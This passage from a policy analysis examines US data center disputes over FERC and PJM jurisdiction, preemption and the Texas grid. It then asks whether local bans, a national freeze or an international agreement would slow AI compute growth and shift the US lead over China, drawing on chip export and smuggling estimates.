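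FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan on October 9, on the grounds that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The commission kept two small pieces, according to Marcellus Drilling News. FERC largely sent the question of whose power to cut back to the states (SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026)).

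The decision is compatible with the June orders, even though FERC used them to claim authority over data centers' transmission service and to tell PJM to report how it would find enough generation for them. Which upgrades a new customer's transmission service requires is a question about the interstate grid. But making one retail customer bring a power plant or lose power before its neighbors is much closer to setting the terms of a retail sale, which the 1935 law leaves to states.

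Six governors had asked PJM in April for mandatory cuts, and FERC said no partly because of state authority. The governors' request could not change that legal limit, because only Congress can expand FERC's authority. States can impose similar terms themselves, as Michigan's commission did when it required DTE to cut off the Saline data center before other customers in an emergency. Covering the whole region this way would require compatible rules from 13 states and Washington, D.C. A state that declined could offer developers more dependable service than its neighbors and still benefit from the reliability that their cuts provided.

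The grid operators answered FERC's June orders on November 16, the last day allowed under a 60-day deadline and an extension of up to 90 days. PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review, which is close to Wright's original suggestion, and other operators focused on flexible demand, bring-your-own-capacity rules and cost transparency (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC still has to rule on the filings, and opponents can then ask for a rehearing and sue. Utility Dive reported that PJM's board warned in May that its rules for cutting data centers' power might not be certain until sometime in 2027. FERC has since rejected most of those rules.

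### Why a shared aim was not enough

Nearly everyone in this dispute says data centers should pay for the power plants they need. They disagree about who should pay when a developer goes bankrupt, opens late, moves, or uses half the power it asked for, since a 15-year contract with a power plant must still be paid. The money can come from the developer, through its collateral, from the utility's shareholders, or from other customers, and each of these groups has someone defending it in the negotiations.

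State lines make this harder because a governor answers to voters who pay bills in one state, and no governor wants to explain why they are paying for a data center in another. The worry is reasonable because PJM spreads half the cost of its largest transmission lines across the whole region in proportion to peak demand, and charges the other half to the areas that use the line most. If a $1 billion line served only data centers in Virginia, a utility elsewhere with 5% of the region's peak demand would still owe about $25 million.

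Data centers can burden neighboring states in ways that are not financial. The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is a planned 67-mile power line across three Maryland counties. PJM approved it largely because of growing demand, including from Northern Virginia's data centers. Farmers along the route would give up land, while Loudoun County, Virginia, collects the taxes on the computers in its data centers. The line needs approval from Maryland's regulators. If they refuse, Marylanders will keep the land but share the effects of a weaker grid.

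Loudoun could in principle compensate the farmers, and developers could compensate every zone that bears a risk for them, but nobody has the authority to arrange it. PJM can bill suppliers but not data centers. A state commission can bill data centers only in its own state. FERC can reject a bad division of costs among zones but cannot control how those costs reach households. In the bus depot example, the town could at least tax the other 99 streets, but PJM's region has no government that could do the same. The governors, who come closest to representing the region's residents, have no vote on PJM's board.

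A regional agreement among state commissions would avoid some of these limits. The commissions could all adopt the same rules on collateral and on whose power is cut first, and leave PJM to calculate each zone's share. Each state could act without a change in federal law. But the states with the most data centers would have to accept stricter terms to protect the others, and no one would be able to enforce the agreement, as with the truces over tax breaks.

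### Would federal preemption settle it?

Congress could change who decides through preemption, in which federal law overrides state or local rules, as it has for other infrastructure. FERC approves routes for interstate gas pipelines, and its approval lets the company take land from unwilling owners. A 1996 law on cell towers is milder. Towns keep their zoning powers, but they may not ban wireless service and must decide applications within a reasonable time. Under a similar law for data centers, Saline Township would keep its zoning power over a site, but Monterey Park could not keep its permanent ban.

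The Trump administration has not proposed anything like this. Its main preemption effort concerns state laws on AI models, such as rules on safety testing or automated decisions. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to sue states over such laws and directed officials to draft legislation overriding them. It also directed those officials not to override state laws on data center infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms.

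The White House published the resulting framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that unduly burden the industry, on the grounds that AI development crosses state lines. For data centers, it asked Congress to speed up federal permits, especially for power plants on the same site, and to protect households from higher electricity costs. It would have let states keep their zoning laws, including the power to decide where AI infrastructure goes.

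States would therefore lose power over AI models but keep it over data centers. There is a case for this division if the only consideration is who is affected, because a model affects people everywhere while a data center's noise affects its neighbors. But the division would not reduce the refusals that supporters of fast construction complain about, and it could increase them. If a state may not regulate what AI companies do with their computers, people who fear AI have even more reason to oppose data centers, which their local officials can still refuse.

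Congress has resisted overriding even state laws on AI models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and supporters failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill that December. Congress does not appear to have passed a preemption law since. The House bill on data centers' electricity costs would not have overridden the states either, because state regulators could have rejected its standard.

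The November election made the kind of preemption law Republicans want less likely. Republicans control both chambers until early January 2027, so supporters could still try to attach one to a must-pass bill in December. After that, Democrats will control the committees and the calendar. Some Democrats would accept limits on state AI laws in exchange for a national law with real safety requirements, and parts of the industry want that too. A deal would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

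Overriding local zoning looks even less likely. Voters in both parties' strongholds had just approved restrictions by large margins, and the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had suggested supporting a local vote. Democrats are more likely to use their majorities to pass national rules on costs. A law that let FERC charge large customers directly for the plants and lines they need would solve more of PJM's problem than overriding zoning would. Democratic governors might resist such a law because it would take power from state commissions.

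### Texas, where one state decides

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid that carries about 90% of the electricity Texans use and has only a few weak links to other states. Texas utilities kept the grid separate for decades, largely to avoid federal regulation. FERC oversees its reliability standards but not its transmission charges or wholesale prices, so none of the six June orders went to ERCOT. The Texas legislature and the state's utility commission can therefore decide nearly everything that PJM, FERC and 13 states have been arguing over.

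In June 2025 the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 6, which covers new customers of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. In an emergency, grid operators can require the newer of these customers to switch to backup power or disconnect. FERC rejected PJM's version of this emergency rule partly because it intruded on state authority, an objection that could not arise in Texas.

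Texas also avoids the fight over a backstop because it has no capacity auction. Plant owners earn money by selling energy, at very high prices when supplies are short, and the state lends public money to companies that build gas plants. Texas taxpayers therefore carry some of the risk that PJM's zones have been trying to shift to one another, but those taxpayers all live in the same state.

Having a single decision-maker has not made the decisions easy in Texas. The state has charged customers for transmission according to how much power they use during four moments of peak demand each summer. A large customer that predicts those moments and briefly shuts down can avoid most of the charge, leaving others to pay for lines it uses all year. Senate Bill 6 required regulators to review the formula, but any change leaves someone in the state worse off. Requests for power still reached hundreds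 of gigawatts, and in August 2026 Governor Abbott paused new grid approvals, which he could do without asking a neighboring governor or FERC.

Because of that independence, Texas can import very little power. During a winter storm in February 2021, much of its generating capacity failed, millions lost electricity, and more than 200 people died. Neighboring grids were also short of power, but stronger connections to them would have helped.

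A PJM state could not easily copy Texas. Governor Shapiro has threatened to take Pennsylvania out of PJM, but power lines would still connect the state to its neighbors. Its plants would still sell power across state lines, and FERC would still regulate those sales.

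## Would slower construction slow AI, and who would gain?

A long national freeze on data center construction would probably slow AI, but the evidence so far suggests that scattered local bans barely would. The effect on China depends at least as much on who can get advanced chips as on how much Americans build. Disputes like the one over PJM's backstop delay electricity for new data centers, and people who want to build fast and people who want a pause both assume that such delays slow AI. They reason that fewer new data centers mean less compute, less compute means less capable AI, and less capable American AI means a stronger China.

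### From buildings to compute

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total computing power in use grows at the same rate, 60% of it is less than a year old. A one-year freeze would then leave companies with only 40% of the compute they would otherwise have had, even if every existing data center kept running.

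That is close to the most a freeze could do, because companies can put new chips in old buildings, and newer chips do much more computing with the same electricity. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit), and its computers draw 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 14 times as much computing power and uses about seven times the electricity, so it gets about twice as much computing power per megawatt. An American company that replaced its oldest chips could make a similar gain without a new site. The Sanders bill would probably stop this, since the U.S. Senate text bars "upgrading" as well as construction, but a local ban on new buildings would not.

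Canceling a data center slows AI less if chips are scarcer than powered buildings, because the chips can go to another site. If powered buildings are scarcer, the chips sit unused. American companies seem to be short of both. The Carnegie Endowment lists grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening limits on American construction. But Epoch AI finds that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and IFP, a think tank that studies technology policy, notes that different generations of Nvidia chips use the same limited memory and packaging capacity. For a particular American project, power and permission to build are usually harder to get than chips. Across the industry, chips are nearly as scarce, so losing a few sites probably reduces total compute by less than their size suggests.

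### From compute to better models

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much AI progress depends on compute. It measures progress by "time horizon", the length of software task an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

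In their model, the time horizon depends on A × C, where C is the compute used to train a model and A is the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. The rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute spent on experiments, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. Since growth in compute drives both larger training runs and better algorithms, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly.

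Even a gradual slowdown in compute growth can delay AI progress by years. OpenAI projects that its compute growth will slow around 2028. Based on that projection, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than the earlier trend implies. For 80% reliability, the predicted delay is seven years.

The result depends on the assumption that compute, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI rapidly without more hardware. If AI can increasingly do the research, a construction freeze will slow progress less than the model predicts.

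Whitfill and colleagues tested their model by comparing larger and smaller versions of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Training compute explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each series of results. This is good evidence that larger training runs produce more capable models, though they do not consider it decisive. The test provides little evidence about whether better algorithms require ever more experiments.

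A freeze would also take time to constrain the leading developers, because they could take a larger share of the world's AI compute. Much of it now goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The developers are already increasing their share. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the total supply.

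Suppose the leading developers use 40% of American AI compute and could raise their share to 80% by outbidding other users. That would double their compute without any new data center. For a company whose compute normally triples each year, doubling equals nearly eight months of growth, so a one-year freeze would set it back only about four months. A second year would set it back nearly twelve more, because other users would have little compute left to outbid them for. The 40% is made up, but the pattern does not depend on it. A freeze would at first mostly hurt smaller users of AI chips, then hurt the developers whose models people fear if it continued.

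Construction may slow somewhat even without a ban. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies used to rent small amounts of compute quickly but now have to build large data centers and expand chip factories, which takes much longer. If so, a freeze would delay AI less than extrapolating from recent growth suggests.

### Training models and serving users

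Developers also divide their compute between making new models and running existing ones for customers. The model in the time-horizon study counts only research and training. If a freeze made AI slower and more expensive to use, but developers protected their training runs, it would do little to slow progress by that measure.

Customers would probably be the first to notice a construction freeze. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI scaling* that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute, largely because newer chips have better memory and connections. If a freeze cut off new supply, companies would have to raise prices or ration use. They could still move chips from serving customers to training, but they would lose revenue that helps pay for the next model.

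*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that developers would spend a freeze doing better research on their existing compute and building power plants for when construction resumed. It is plausible that they would build power plants, and this would shorten the delay. But the Sanders bill counts all structures on connected sites with the same owner as part of a data center, so it might ban building a power plant next to the computers, though it would not ban building one elsewhere.

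### Power and chips in the United States and China

China is building power plants much faster than the United States. Its total generating capacity was 3,750 GW at the end of October 2025, 17.3% more than a year earlier, according to CEEP-BIT's *Weekly Energy News*, a bulletin from an energy research center in Beijing. That implies growth of about 550 GW. The United States added 53 GW in 2025, and developers planned 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). More than half of the planned 86 GW is solar, and over a quarter is batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it.

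The United States leads China by much more in AI computing than in ordinary computing. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the bank MUFG, counts 33.4 million installed servers in the United States and 21.2 million in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

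| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity added | 53 GW in 2025 | 398 GW in January–October 2025 |
| Installed servers | 33.4 million | 21.2 million |
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Computer power at one large AI site | 1,246 MW (Colossus 2) | 170 MW (Horinger) |
| AI compute produced in 2026, Nvidia = 100 | 100 (Nvidia) | Less than 4 (Huawei) |

China's shortage is of chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. At Horinger's efficiency, computers with that much power would draw about 4 GW, less than 1% of the generating capacity China added in a year. (Solar and wind plants run well below their full capacity, but the margin is large enough to allow for that.)

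Huawei cannot fill the gap soon, mainly because Chinese factories make too little high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Without foreign memory, Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would reach only about 11%. Chinese chips also have buggy, poorly documented software, so Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

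China trails America by much less in AI models than in computing power. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China as level with a group of advanced democracies in AI models, but far behind in chips and cloud computing. Others still see an American lead in models, but hardly anyone thinks it is seven to one. This weakens the claim that compute decides who is ahead. Chinese developers may be learning from published American work or using rented American chips abroad, and in either case faster American progress would speed up China's too. Compute could still matter more for running AI across an economy or an army than for building one good model.

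### Chip sales compared with blocked buildings

How much AI compute China gets also depends on trade decisions in Washington and Beijing that are unrelated to American zoning. In November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had allowed sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing wants to depend less on American technology. An H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, so those chips would have added about 30% to the compute China had at the end of 2025.

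By comparison, Salo counts between 3 and 9 GW of American projects as delayed or canceled. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 3 GW corresponds to roughly 2.8 million H100s. If the United States had seven times China's compute, permanently losing that much would have cut its advantage to just under six times, while letting the chips in Hong Kong through would have cut it to about five and a half. A loss of 9 GW would matter much more, but many of the projects will probably still go ahead.

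Selling China more AI chips would shrink the American lead by more than any plausible set of local data center bans. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. In IFP's worst case for unrestricted exports, the American advantage in compute falls to 1.2 times. A politician who overrides local bans to stay ahead of China, but also supports selling it those chips, would lose more of the lead through the sales than the overrides would preserve.

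### Where blocked projects would go

When a town refuses a data center, the developer is most likely to move the project to another site in the United States. On-site power makes moving easier because a developer that brings its own gas turbines can choose land where the grid is weak, but it doesn't overcome a town's refusal.

A national freeze would close all those sites at once, so developers would have to look abroad. Canada is nearby and has gas and hydroelectric power. The investor Kevin O'Leary has proposed Wonder Valley, a campus of up to 7.5 GW in Alberta. But in 2025 the province's grid operator limited new large connections to 1.2 GW through 2028, so a campus that large would have to generate most of its own electricity.

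The Persian Gulf has more money and fewer obstacles to permits. In 2025 the Emirati company G42 and American partners, including OpenAI, announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually reach 5 GW. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, which opposes the Sanders bill, cites a projection that data center capacity in the whole Middle East will rise from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. Either that projection is too low or most of the Abu Dhabi campus is a long way off. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin alone should reach almost the 2.3 GW that the region is projected to add. War is also a risk, and in April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

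Asterisk's best example of displacement is Singapore, which paused new data centers between 2019 and 2022. Construction in the region continued, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. This is good evidence that one small country cannot stop a regional boom, but weaker evidence about the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. Carnegie found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appeared to have less computing power than one Amazon campus for Anthropic. Other countries could begin to replace several years of American construction, but they could not do it quickly.

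### Whether export limits would stop the move

The Sanders bill is meant to prevent even that by banning chip exports for AI use to countries without comparable laws. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips and can ship them to Abu Dhabi without their entering the United States, but the US government already controls many such shipments. The H200s bound for China came from Taiwan and still needed its permission. The Commerce Department could probably control shipments of most advanced chips in the same way, although a ban on sales to nearly every ally would be far broader than anything it has tried.

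A foreign company can also use American chips without importing any, by renting them over the internet. The bill has no explicit rule about this, but the Trump administration issued one aimed at China in mid-November 2026. Data centers abroad must now identify any users that are companies from countries such as China, Russia or Iran (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need new licenses, because officials think middlemen there are more likely to divert them (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

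Smuggling is the main reason to doubt that export limits would hold completely. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. One sign of this is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Sanders bill would give smugglers many more customers.

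Still, a multi-gigawatt campus is much harder to hide than a few crates of servers, and Microsoft or Google would risk prosecution by supplying one illegally. The limits would therefore probably stop American companies from moving their largest projects abroad. The limits are weaker politically. Asterisk argues that the United States would be using its temporary control over chips to push labor and environmental rules on unwilling partners, giving them more reason to develop their own chips. Allies might accept that pressure for a treaty against catastrophic AI, but they would be unlikely to accept it for a law that also requires union jobs at data centers.

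### Local bans, a national freeze and an international agreement

The next table compares these limits over one year. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. World AI compute starts at 100, with 72 in the United States, 10 in China and 18 elsewhere. Without limits, it grows 2.5-fold outside China and 1.5-fold in China. The Chinese rate is roughly the yearly pace Epoch AI projects for Horinger. Local bans block 10% of new American compute, and four-fifths of the blocked compute moves to other American sites within the year.

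| | World AI compute after a year | US compute for each unit in China | World's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 240 | 12 | None |
| Scattered local bans | 238 | 12 | 4 days |
| National freeze, a quarter of blocked compute moves abroad | 159 | 4.8 | 5–6 months |
| National freeze with export limits that work | 105 | 4.8 | 11 months |
| International agreement that holds | 100 | 7.2 | 12 months |

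Local bans would cause a longer delay if none of the blocked projects moved elsewhere, but it would still be under three weeks. The bans would have to spread to most of the good sites in the country to cause a delay of months.

About half of the effect of a national freeze comes from the export limits. In the table's figures without those limits, a quarter of the blocked compute moves abroad in a single year. That share is high, since moving that much would take at least 7 GW of new data centers, three times what Asterisk projects the Middle East will add in five years. The table's delays are also for compute, and the leading developers' models would be delayed less in the first year if those companies could take chips from other users.

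After a one-year American freeze, the United States would still lead China by nearly five to one, though without the freeze its lead might have been twelve to one. If the freeze continued and China kept growing at the same pace, China would catch up after about five years. It would catch up sooner if Beijing let in more Nvidia chips, or if the foreign factories that had lost their American customers found a way to supply China.

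In the table, an international agreement slows AI the most and offers something to both countries. China ends the year in a better position relative to the United States than if nobody had stopped, and the United States does better than if it had stopped alone. Chinese leaders might still refuse if they expected to catch up later. Huawei hopes to overcome its disadvantage by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip made that way is not due until 2030, so Chinese leaders could see an agreement as holding China in place while it is weakest.

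Each side would also need to know that the other had stopped. If China secretly kept building at the table's pace, it would add the equivalent of about a million H100s in a year, or a dozen data centers the size of Horinger. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images, so governments would have a fair chance of noticing a dozen more. They would find it much harder to tell what the computers were doing in existing data centers, where a developer could keep improving its models.

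### What each side would have to show

Supporters of fast construction would have to show that blocked projects are canceled or delayed for years instead of moving to another county. Chips sitting unused for lack of buildings with power would be good evidence of this. Supporters would also have to show that the lost compute affects the contest with China more than chip sales and smuggling do. Evidence that data centers are important to AI is not enough, because almost everyone in the debate already agrees that they are.

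Supporters of a pause have to show that the leading developers could not take over other companies' compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much compute five of the top developers use for research, training and serving customers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), which should help. Supporters also need evidence that algorithms improve much more slowly when compute stops growing. If a developer's compute stayed flat for a year while its models kept improving at the usual rate, that would be strong evidence against their case.

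Critics who say a freeze would only move data centers abroad need to show that foreign sites could get the power, permits and chips to replace American ones, even if Congress banned chip exports. The bill's supporters face a harder question, raised in Asterisk, about what they would do with the time. A delay of a few months makes AI safer only if researchers or governments use it to do something they would not have done otherwise.
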